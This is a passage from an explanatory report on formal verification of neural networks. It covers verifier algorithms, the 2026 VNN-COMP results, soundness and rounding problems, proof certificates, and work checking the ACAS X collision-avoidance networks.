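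Only experiments can show how large a network can be before exact verification becomes impractical. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that NP-completeness makes it intractable above a few thousand neurons, but the theorem contains no such threshold. In an experiment the paper describes, an exact method took hours to calculate the fraction of inputs that networks with 300 neurons got wrong, and it did not finish within 24 hours on slightly larger ones. Calculating that fraction takes more work than finding a single counterexample because the method has to account for every region.

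The networks in the hardness proof are also artificial, with exact weights that training would be unlikely to produce. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to the weights does not generally remove the difficulty. Its proof uses formulas in which either all clauses can be true together or at least a tenth are false under every assignment. For a formula with m clauses, the network's highest output differs between the two cases by at least m/30. Because this difference grows with m, noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 in every weight changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on the noisy networks could therefore still solve the hard formulas quickly.

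The result still concerns networks that someone designed to be hard. Soltanalian states explicitly that it does not show that typical trained networks are.

### ReLUs that can switch

A ReLU matters to the search only if it is on for some of the inputs under study and off for others. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call such ReLUs unstable. In the network that computes the larger of two readings, x and y, the first ReLU is always on when the readings are above zero. If y is always at least 50, the second is always on too. If x is also at most 50, the third is always off, and the network is a single linear formula.

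If u ReLUs are unstable, a verifier has to consider at most 2ᵘ combinations, however many other ReLUs the network has. Katz and colleagues found that their verifier could ignore many ReLUs during its search, which made the search space at least ten times smaller.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to this difficulty. Suppose the first layer of a network slides a filter of 3 by 3 pixels over the 28 by 28 image. The filter fits in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, each with its own ReLU, but every position uses the same nine weights and one constant, so the layer has only ten parameters. A layer that connects every pixel to each of 676 ReLUs has 530,660. Both layers have at most 2⁶⁷⁶ on-off combinations, although the second has about 53,000 times as many parameters. Extra parameters make each case slower to calculate, but each extra unstable ReLU can double the number of cases.

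More inputs tend to make more ReLUs unstable. Suppose every weight of a ReLU is 0.05 or −0.05 and every input can move by 0.01 in either direction. With five inputs, the ReLU's total z can move by up to 0.0025, which is rarely enough to switch it. With 784 inputs, z can move by up to 0.39, and with 3,072, by up to 1.54. Designers usually start training with smaller weights when a ReLU has more inputs, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

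Verification is therefore easiest for networks with few inputs, or for a very small region around one input. A wider region contains more of the cases that matter, but also more unstable ReLUs.

### No specification for a pedestrian

Faster verifiers would still need a precise specification to check the network against. A car's vision network should report a pedestrian exactly when the image shows one, but a verifier cannot use this requirement because nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. Bollig makes the same point about recognising dogs and cats, and adds that if we could write such a definition, we would probably not need the network. Similarly, the thermal-camera network in the reactor example should estimate the temperature to within a few degrees, but the verifier has only the pixel values and no formula for the true temperature.

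Researchers therefore prove substitutes, most often local robustness. They take an image x with a known correct label and choose a distance ε. The network is locally robust at x if it gives the correct label for every image x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

This claim is precise and covers a huge number of images. It rules out failures in which tiny changes to a picture alter the network's answer. A person supplies the correct label for the original image, and the proof extends that judgement to slightly altered versions of it.

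A local robustness proof covers only images within a small distance ε of the original, and a new scene is almost always further away. Suppose an image shows a white post one pixel wide and 28 pixels tall against a black background. If the camera turns slightly and the post moves one pixel to the side, 56 pixels change by 255 levels each. A proof with ε = 1 does not cover the new image, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Nor does it cover most changes to the scene itself. Kwiatkowska and Zhang mention that cars have misread real road signs, including one on which someone had altered the digit 3. Such a change affects only part of the image, but it changes that part by far more than a small ε allows.

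Proving robustness around more images does not solve this. Ten thousand proofs with ε = 1 cover at most about 10³⁷⁸ of the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. Almost all the rest are static that no camera would record, so the proofs need to cover only realistic street scenes. But nobody can describe the set of such scenes precisely enough to show that the proofs cover it.

Engineers cannot simply increase ε either. If ε is 128 levels, every pixel of every image can change to a brightness of 128, so every image's region contains the same plain grey picture. A network cannot give that picture two different labels, so it cannot be robust at this distance around both an image of a pedestrian and an image of an empty road. Even at much smaller values of ε, some of the allowed changes would remove the pedestrian, which would change the correct answer.

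A useless network can also be robust. Some definitions require only that the network give the same answer near x as at x, even if that answer is wrong. For example, a network that always reports an empty road meets this requirement.

Bollig lists other properties that engineers can state without defining the objects in a picture. One is that two networks always give the same answer. If this holds, a small network could safely replace a large one, but it would also repeat all the large one's mistakes.

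People can write a complete specification, however, when a network approximates a function they can already calculate. For the network with two readings, "within 1 of the larger reading" is a complete specification, and the input (100, 0) is a counterexample to it. Engineers train such networks because a small network can take less memory or time than the original calculation, as in the aircraft collision-avoidance system described in a later section. That system's inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so experts can also state directly what it should do when another aircraft is far away. For a network that estimates the boiling point of water from the pressure in a reactor, an engineer can specify the largest acceptable deviation from published steam tables at every pressure.

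## How do neural network verifiers work, and what could they prove in 2026?

A neural network verifier takes a network, a range for each input and a specification of the output, and returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". Most verifiers first search for a counterexample, then calculate limits on the output, and split the problem into cases if the limits are too loose. In 2026 the best verifier settled 94% of the problems in the main part of the field's yearly competition, some of which involved networks with millions of parameters. But the proofs about large image networks covered only very small changes to single images.

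### A network with two ReLUs

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. It calculates

a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂

A = ReLU(a) and B = ReLU(b)

y = A + B

The specification is that y never exceeds 2.5.

Searching for an input that breaks the specification takes less computation than the other steps. Most verifiers use a gradient search, which calculates how to change the inputs so that y rises fastest, takes a small step in that direction, moves back into the permitted range if necessary, and repeats. Starting from x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.1, a and b are both positive, so y = 2x₁. The search raises x₁ until it reaches 1, where y is 2. If the specification had limited y to 1.9, this input would be a counterexample and the verifier could stop. With a limit of 2.5, the search finds no counterexample, but this does not prove that none exists.

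Interval bounds are the simplest way to attempt a proof. Both a and b lie between −2 and 2, so A and B lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. A reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and B reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both be 2 at once. Intervals don't capture this connection, just as interval analysis of an ordinary program doesn't capture the connection between two variables in a loop.

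Linear relaxation keeps some of it. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that the ReLU never crosses. For an input z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never more than z/2 + 1, the line that joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. Therefore

y ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which gives a better limit than 4 but still not a proof.

The verifier now splits the problem into two cases. If a is zero or more, A is on and equals a exactly. If a is zero or less, A is off and equals 0. In both cases, one of the two approximations disappears.

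| Case | Upper limit on y | Largest value of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x₁ + 2 | 3 |
| A off | b/2 + 1 | 2 |
| A on | a + b/2 + 1 | 3 |
| A on and B on | a + b = 2x₁ | 2 |
| A on and B off | a | 2 |

With A off, the limit is low enough. With A on, it is still 3, so the verifier splits that case by whether B is on or off. The resulting three cases cover every input, and y is at most 2 in each, which proves the specification. Since y equals 2 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the true maximum is 2.

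A verifier can split the input range instead. If x₁ is between 0.5 and 1, then a and b are between −0.5 and 2, the lines fit the ReLUs more closely, and the limit on y is 2.4. For x₁ between 0 and 0.5 the limit is 1.8, and for x₁ below 0 it is about 1.3. Together, these limits also prove the specification. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, but halving each of an image's 3,072 inputs once would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

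### Exact methods

Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, searches for either an input that makes y at least 2.5 or a proof that none exists. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints. Reluplex treats a and A as separate variables and at first does not enforce the rule that connects them. It might begin with x₁ = x₂ = 0 and A = B = 1.25. These values satisfy all the linear constraints, but the rule requires A and B to be 0 for this input.

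Reluplex then repairs the ReLUs one at a time. To make A correct, it could move to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.25, which makes a 1.25. But this makes b 0.75, which does not match B. Correcting B as well would require a and b both to be 1.25, but their sum, 2x₁, cannot exceed 2. When repairs to the same ReLU keep failing, Reluplex splits it into an "on" case and an "off" case. Here it ends with the same three cases as in the table. In each, the linear constraints contradict y ≥ 2.5, so no such input exists.

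This method is complete, but every step involves solving linear constraints exactly, and each split can double the number of cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original runs on aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Mixed-integer programming handles the same cases with a general-purpose optimiser. It gives each ReLU an extra variable, d, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. For A, the constraints are:

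A ≥ 0, A ≥ a, A ≤ 2d and A ≤ a + 2(1 − d)

The constraints force A to equal a when d is 1 and to be 0 when d is 0. The optimiser first allows d to be a fraction, which turns the task into an ordinary linear problem and gives an answer of 3, the same as from linear relaxation. It then fixes each d at 0 or 1 until it reaches the true maximum of 2.

The 2s in these constraints come from the limits on a. If an engineer supplied limits of −100 and 100 instead, the first answer would be 101 and the optimiser would have more work. Mixed-integer programming therefore also depends on good bounds. It suits smaller networks, because the optimiser must solve a linear problem for each case it examines.

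### Bound propagation and α,β-CROWN

The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It replaces most of the linear problems with quicker calculations suited to a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs thousands of similar operations at once.

It applies linear relaxation backwards through the network. It starts with a formula for the output in terms of the last layer, replaces each ReLU with a line, substitutes the formula for the layer before, and continues until only the inputs remain. The largest value of a linear formula over a box of inputs is easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the formula larger.

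Only unstable ReLUs, which can switch within the input range, need an approximation. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, explain that the upper line is fixed but many lower lines are valid. ReLU(z) is never less than αz for any α between 0 and 1. In the two-ReLU network, α = 1 gives only that y is at least 2x₁, and so at least −2, while α = 0 gives the exact lower limit, 0. The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to choosing a good α for each unstable ReLU by gradient steps, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

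To draw the lines, the verifier first needs limits on each ReLU's input, so it has to bound the earlier layers too. Poor limits there quickly make the final bounds useless. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used simple intervals for some of these limits in networks that classify handwritten digits. This changed the final bounds by up to 6 in a network with four layers of 256 ReLUs, and by up to 792 in one with six layers.

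If the bounds do not settle the question, the verifier turns to branch and bound, which generalises the splitting in the table. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe it as a loop:

1. Take a case from the list of unsettled ones. At the start, the list holds only the original problem.
2. Calculate a bound on the output for that case.
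3. If the bound satisfies the specification, the case needs no more work.
4. If not, choose an unstable ReLU and add two new cases to the list, one with it on and one with it off.

If the list is empty, the specification holds everywhere. The order of splitting matters, so tools use rules of thumb to pick the ReLUs likely to improve the bound most.

Each split also restricts the inputs. If both ReLUs in the small network are off, a and b are zero or less, so x₁, half their sum, is too. A calculation that uses only the original input ranges would not account for this and would allow x₁ to reach 1. α,β-CROWN includes these restrictions by adding multiples of the split conditions to its formulas. The multipliers are the "β" in its name, and it adjusts them in the same way as α. This lets it calculate bounds for thousands of cases together on a GPU without solving a linear problem for each.

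Real searches can be much smaller than the worst case. For five image networks, Ren and colleagues recorded search trees of 163 to 2,535 cases, whereas just 40 unstable ReLUs could produce a trillion. They noticed that bounds usually improve steadily with each split, so their tool makes several splits at once and goes back if it has made too many. This reduced average running times by 17% to 30%.

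Memory is often the tighter limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with 4,096 inputs and one layer of 262,144 ReLUs. Its main weight matrix takes up about 4 gigabytes, but bounding the output for a batch of 2,048 images took nearly 27 gigabytes. Splitting the work across two GPUs halved the memory each needed. During branch and bound, the separate α values for each ReLU took up more memory than the weights.

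### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier that makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The method works on networks of any size because it does not analyse their calculations.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. Suppose the noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the commonest answer with probability p, which is more than a half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within a distance

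R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. This works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all produce the same answer, they can use the formula for failure-free testing to conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is above 0.99993. This gives a distance of 3.8σ. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, the distance is 0.95, which is equivalent to changing every value in a 32 by 32 colour image by about four levels out of 255.

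This guarantee is statistical, because there is up to one chance in a thousand that the samples gave a wrong result. More sampling extends the guaranteed distance only slowly, and doubling it with the same noise would take more than 500 trillion copies. Stronger noise also extends the distance, but hides more of the picture.

The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, which might misclassify the clean image even though it gets most of the noisy copies right. To benefit from it, a car would have to use the smoothed classifier on the road and run the network many times for each camera image.

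### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Seven tools completed the 2025 edition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were 13.

Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, often one or two minutes. The organisers run the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 guesses in 16 are right. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 groups, called benchmarks, and an extended track had another 245 problems in six. The networks had between about a hundred and 138 million parameters, and between one and about 1.2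 million inputs.

α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. It settled 3,164 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It settled every problem in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. This table shows its results on a selection.

| What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a simulated drone stable | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 100% |
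| Classify sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Compute artificial functions of two numbers | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 100% |
| Predict settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 62 | 6 | 99% |
| Recognise objects as a camera moves | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 99% |
| Classify photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
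| Classify small photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| Classify small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Recognise road signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Classify small photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 62% |

Settled problems include those where the verifier found a counterexample, so a high share settled does not mean that the networks are safe. Most of the answers for the sentence classifiers were counterexamples, as were all of those for the road signs. The shares also depend on which problems the organisers accepted. The team that supplied the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet problems left out images that a basic form of bound propagation could settle. Without that filter, α,β-CROWN would probably settle more than 80% of the CIFAR-100 problems and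 89% of the Tiny ImageNet problems.

A deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds, but never splits a problem into cases. It settled 1,551 problems in the main track, about half as many as α,β-CROWN. It settled 149 of 150 problems on networks that classify malware, but found no proofs on CIFAR-100.

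### Does proof fail beyond a few thousand neurons?

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the benchmark for VGG16, a network with about 13.6 million ReLUs. It took less than half a minute for each of 15 properties and about 18 minutes for each of the other three. These results do not fit Levy and Perl's statement that verification becomes intractable above a few thousand neurons.

The best tools can also fail on small networks. One benchmark uses networks with only 1,750 ReLUs that classify digits and small photographs. With about 30 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 28 of 180. A longer time limit might have helped, but the number of neurons alone clearly does not determine whether a tool will succeed.

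The type of calculation also affects how hard a network is to verify, as the vision transformers show. A transformer combines information from different parts of an image by multiplying varying quantities together, and these products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The two transformers in the competition are tiny, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The specifications allow each pixel value to change by 1/255, a single brightness level. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsettled after 100 seconds each.

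How much of the input space a proof has to cover matters most. The proofs that cover a wide range of input values come from networks with few input variables. The networks that compute functions of two numbers have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, and α,β-CROWN settled questions about their whole input range. In another benchmark, a specification has to hold in every state of a control system with two to six variables. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

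For images, the proofs cover very little. In the moving-camera benchmark, the supplied example moves the camera by 0.01 millimetres or turns it by 0.00025 degrees. The VGG16 properties range from a change to one pixel to slight changes to every pixel, but each property covers only a single photograph.

Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks this way to classify small photographs and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In this table, "proved correct" means the network classifies the image correctly and the verifier proved it would do so for every permitted change to the image.

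| Network and permitted change per pixel value | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 84% | 66% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85% | 60% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57% | 35% | 1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41% | 28% | 2% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The wider network is slightly more accurate than the narrower one, but the verifier proved less about it. The verifier ran out of time on 14% of the wider network's images, so the share that this network would always classify correctly could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. For the network that tolerates changes of 8/255, the verifier settled nearly every image, so the low figure of 35% is due to the network, and a faster verifier would hardly improve it.

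Verifiers can therefore prove narrow properties of some very large networks, and can prove properties over wide input ranges when a network has few inputs. No proof in the competition covers all the images a camera might record.

### A verifier written mostly by an AI model

The runner-up in both tracks was vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. The name comes from "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI model writes it.

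vibecheck combines existing methods, including linear bounds with adjustable α, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on a GPU. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN and more than 400 ahead of the third-placed tool, PyRAT. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

This shows that writing a competitive verifier no longer takes a research group several years, although Bak had worked on verifiers for years and a beginner might not have been able to do the same. It also makes independent checks more important, because an AI model wrote most of the code and a verifier is useful only if people can trust its answers.

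### Wrong answers

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a reported proof is much harder to check. The competition did not require tools to supply their proofs, so the organisers could show that a reported proof was false only if another tool found a counterexample or they knew the answer in advance.

| Tool | Wrong answers in the main track |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
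| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |
| CORA | 1 |
| vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright | 0 |

These figures include counterexamples that did not work, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate's developer blamed a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT settled 89% of the sentence problems correctly but scored nothing on them, because the penalties for its 86 wrong answers exceeded the points its correct answers earned.

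Two benchmarks test soundness directly. SAT ReLU turns logical formulas into networks, much as the proof of NP-completeness does, and its designer knows in advance which of the 100 formulas have solutions. Four tools answered every question correctly. SoundnessBench contains networks whose makers hid counterexamples where a gradient search is unlikely to find them. Of its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 14, found counterexamples to 45 and got one wrong. SuperSimple, which relies on an ordinary gradient search, found none of the counterexamples. PyRAT found only seven, but for the rest it answered "unknown", as a sound verifier should, instead of reporting false proofs.

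Other benchmarks would not catch false proofs. The suppliers of the vision transformer problems removed images for which they could find counterexamples, and warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT reported proofs for all 200 of these problems, at about a second each, including many that no other tool could settle. A program that always answered "proved" would have received the same score. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its results here need independent confirmation.

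Verifiers can also earn points without a proof. SobolBox earned points for 204 properties that it reported as true after sampling and optimisation, although its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV can use a statistical method on larger networks.

Agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence than it looks because the tools can share faults, just as separately written programs often fail together. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all calculate bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, so a fault in it could lead all three to the same false proof.

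### Rounding errors

Mathematical proofs usually treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. For example, a network that calculates ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 for x between 0 and 1 returns x in exact arithmetic. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding x changes nothing and the network returns 0. A mathematically correct proof that the output is at least 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.5 would therefore not hold when the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic.

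Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, so the errors are usually tiny. They matter when an output lies very close to its limit or when someone looks for them on purpose. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit rounding errors to break robustness claims.

Verifiers round numbers as well. LeCates and Wu state that their tool's bounds, like those of other leading tools, are guaranteed only up to rounding errors. A verifier can keep its bounds valid by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down, but this makes it slower. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

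Even if a verifier rounds carefully, its limits on a network's exact output may not contain the output that the deployed network produces, which depends on the precision of the hardware and the order in which it adds numbers. Szász and colleagues pointed this out in *No Soundness in the Real World*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025. They built networks that detect these details and change their behaviour accordingly, and used them to mislead every verifier they tested. A malicious supplier might build such a network, though an ordinary developer would not. An engineer who wants a proof about the deployed system has to model its arithmetic too.

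Tools gave conflicting answers in the competition's benchmark of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem received both answers, yet the organisers penalised nobody. Their rules for 2026 probably explain why. A counterexample that violates the output limit only with an allowed error of 0.0001 still earns full points, but does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. The organisers introduced this rule because rounding can make the same input pass on one program and fail on another.

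### Proofs that another program can check

A more reliable approach is for the verifier to produce a certificate, a record that a simpler program can check. For the two-ReLU network, the certificate would list the three final cases and the linear limit for each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every input, that each line is on the correct side of its ReLU, and that no limit exceeds 2.5. The checker would not need to search, and it would not matter who or what had written the verifier. But for a large network, the checker would have to repeat the arithmetic for every layer in every case.

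*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this kind of checking in the proof assistant Lean. A developer defines a network once, and TorchLean uses that definition to run the network, calculate bounds and prove theorems. It can interpret the network with exact numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals. It also accepts bounds from outside verifiers such as the CROWN family, but only after checking them against the definition in Lean.

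Using one definition also addresses errors introduced by file conversion. Developers normally convert a trained network to a standard file format before they verify it, and the conversion can change what the network computes. For example, the converted network might treat the edges of an image differently. A verifier could then produce a valid proof about the converted network that doesn't apply to the one in use.

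TorchLean's developers have tried it on small selections of competition-style problems, not the full set. Its proofs also don't cover the GPU routines, and most large networks run on GPUs. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates from every tool in the competition as a longer-term goal.

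## How far has a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance been assured?

ACAS X is a family of systems, developed under the FAA, that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers calculate the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and store it in a table. The table is too large for the memory of current aircraft computers, so researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce it. Since 2017, other researchers have used enumeration, proof and simulation to check these networks. They have proved that some versions avoid collisions under idealised conditions, found collisions in another, and built one that matches its table at every stored point. None of this work covers a full-sized system in real traffic.

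### From a decision table to a network

Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which the FAA developed after a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s. ACAS X is its successor. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, advises a remote pilot to turn left or right. Both aim to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

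Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how designers calculate the table. They divide the possible encounters into states, each with its own positions, speeds and previous advisory. The score Q of giving advisory a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate reward, which is strongly negative for a near-collision and slightly negative for disturbing the pilot. T is the probability that the encounter will be in state s′ a second later. The sum runs over all possible states s′, and "max" takes the score of the best advisory in each. The factor γ gives later events less weight. The computer starts with every score at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle, a method called dynamic programming. In flight, the system gives the advisory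 with the highest score.

The table therefore allows some risk in return for fewer alerts. Suppose the scoring deducts 1,000 points for a near-collision and one point for an advisory. If the risk of a near-collision is one in 2,000 without an advisory and a climb would remove it, the expected score is −0.5 with no advisory and −1 with a climb advisory, so the system issues no advisory.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw scores in the ACAS Xu table take up hundreds of gigabytes. Keeping only about one value in 180 reduces the table to just over 2 gigabytes, but a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes. Katz and colleagues studied an early set of 45 networks that replaced this table and needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft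 reach the same altitude. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for a weak or strong turn to either side and for "clear of conflict", which means the pilot need do nothing.

Because parts of ACAS X were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer also released two simplified systems for research, VCAS for vertical advice and HCAS for turn advice.

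### Proving which advice is safe

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the ACAS X development team to check the table itself in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). For each vertical advisory, they derived a "safe region", which is a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory prevents a near-collision.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing head-on at 800 feet per second, and the system issues an advisory for one to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. If the pilot responds at once with a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft takes about 5.5 seconds to rise 100 feet. It has to do so before the two come within 500 feet horizontally. They close about 4,400 feet in that time, so the advisory is safe only if the intruder is more than about 4,900 feet away. A five-second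 reaction time adds at least another 4,000 feet to the distance needed.

The researchers used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They proved that if an encounter starts in a safe region, and the system only gives advisories whose safe regions contain the current state, no near-collision will occur. The proof is an induction like the one for the train doors, with the safe region as the invariant. It covers every way the pilot might comply and any number of advisory changes.

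The theorem assumes perfect sensors, a pilot who complies within a set time, two aircraft that never turn, and an intruder that keeps a constant vertical speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes the restrictions on the intruder by treating the encounter as a game between two independent players.

The proof had already covered all possible futures, so checking a table entry took only simple arithmetic. Jeannin's team compared all 648,591,384,375 points of one version of the table with the safe regions. Assuming a three-second reaction time, they found 15.2 billion points (2.3%) where the table's advice was outside its safe region and another advisory would have been inside its own. The remaining 97.7% include points where the team could not prove any advisory safe.

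In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 1,200 feet above it and descending at the same rate, and they will meet horizontally in 22 seconds. If neither pilot does anything, they will pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table advises the first pilot not to climb. The pilot levels off, and the aircraft pass within 67 feet of each other. The developers traced the fault largely to a poor estimate of horizontal timing and began correcting it.

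Many of the other counterexamples were false alarms, because the system could have corrected its advice a few seconds later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore also accepted an advisory if a later one could still prevent the near-collision. This reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how the pilot was assumed to react. The full set of comparisons took eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores.

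Even this enumeration left gaps, because ACAS X interpolates between the stored points. Suppose advisory A scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, B scores 0 and then 10, and C scores 6 at both. Halfway between the points, A and B each score 5, so the system chooses C, though it is best at neither point. Jeannin's team therefore called the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

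### Ten properties of the networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, the exact verifier described in the previous section, on the ACAS Xu networks. They checked ten properties that sensible advice should have, and their results cover every input in each property's range, not only the stored points.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time for solved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Clear of conflict" never scores badly when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
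| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. The network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The network gives consistent advice in one particular region | 1 for each | All proved | 89 hours |
| 7. The network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | – |
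| 8. With large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", it advises only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The researchers later judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real disagreement between the network and the table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so Katz's team did not claim that the proofs were fully sound.

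Properties 3 and 4 require advice to turn when an intruder is straight ahead, but they do not prevent a collision. A network could alternate every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn. Every decision would satisfy both properties, but the aircraft would weave along its original path into the intruder. To rule this out, a proof has to include how the aircraft moves and what the network advises next.

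Some properties of single decisions guarantee a safe flight if they are derived from a model of the aircraft's motion, as Jeannin's team did. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) approximated safe regions with straight boundaries so that Reluplex could check networks against them, and found thousands of inputs for which the networks gave unsafe advice. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes an exhaustive analysis of the VCAS networks for intruders in level flight. This analysis also found unsafe advice, including a case where a network advised a descent when the pilot was already under orders to climb.

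### Following an encounter from start to finish

Another approach is to work out every state that an encounter can reach when the network controls it. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for VCAS and HCAS in 2019:

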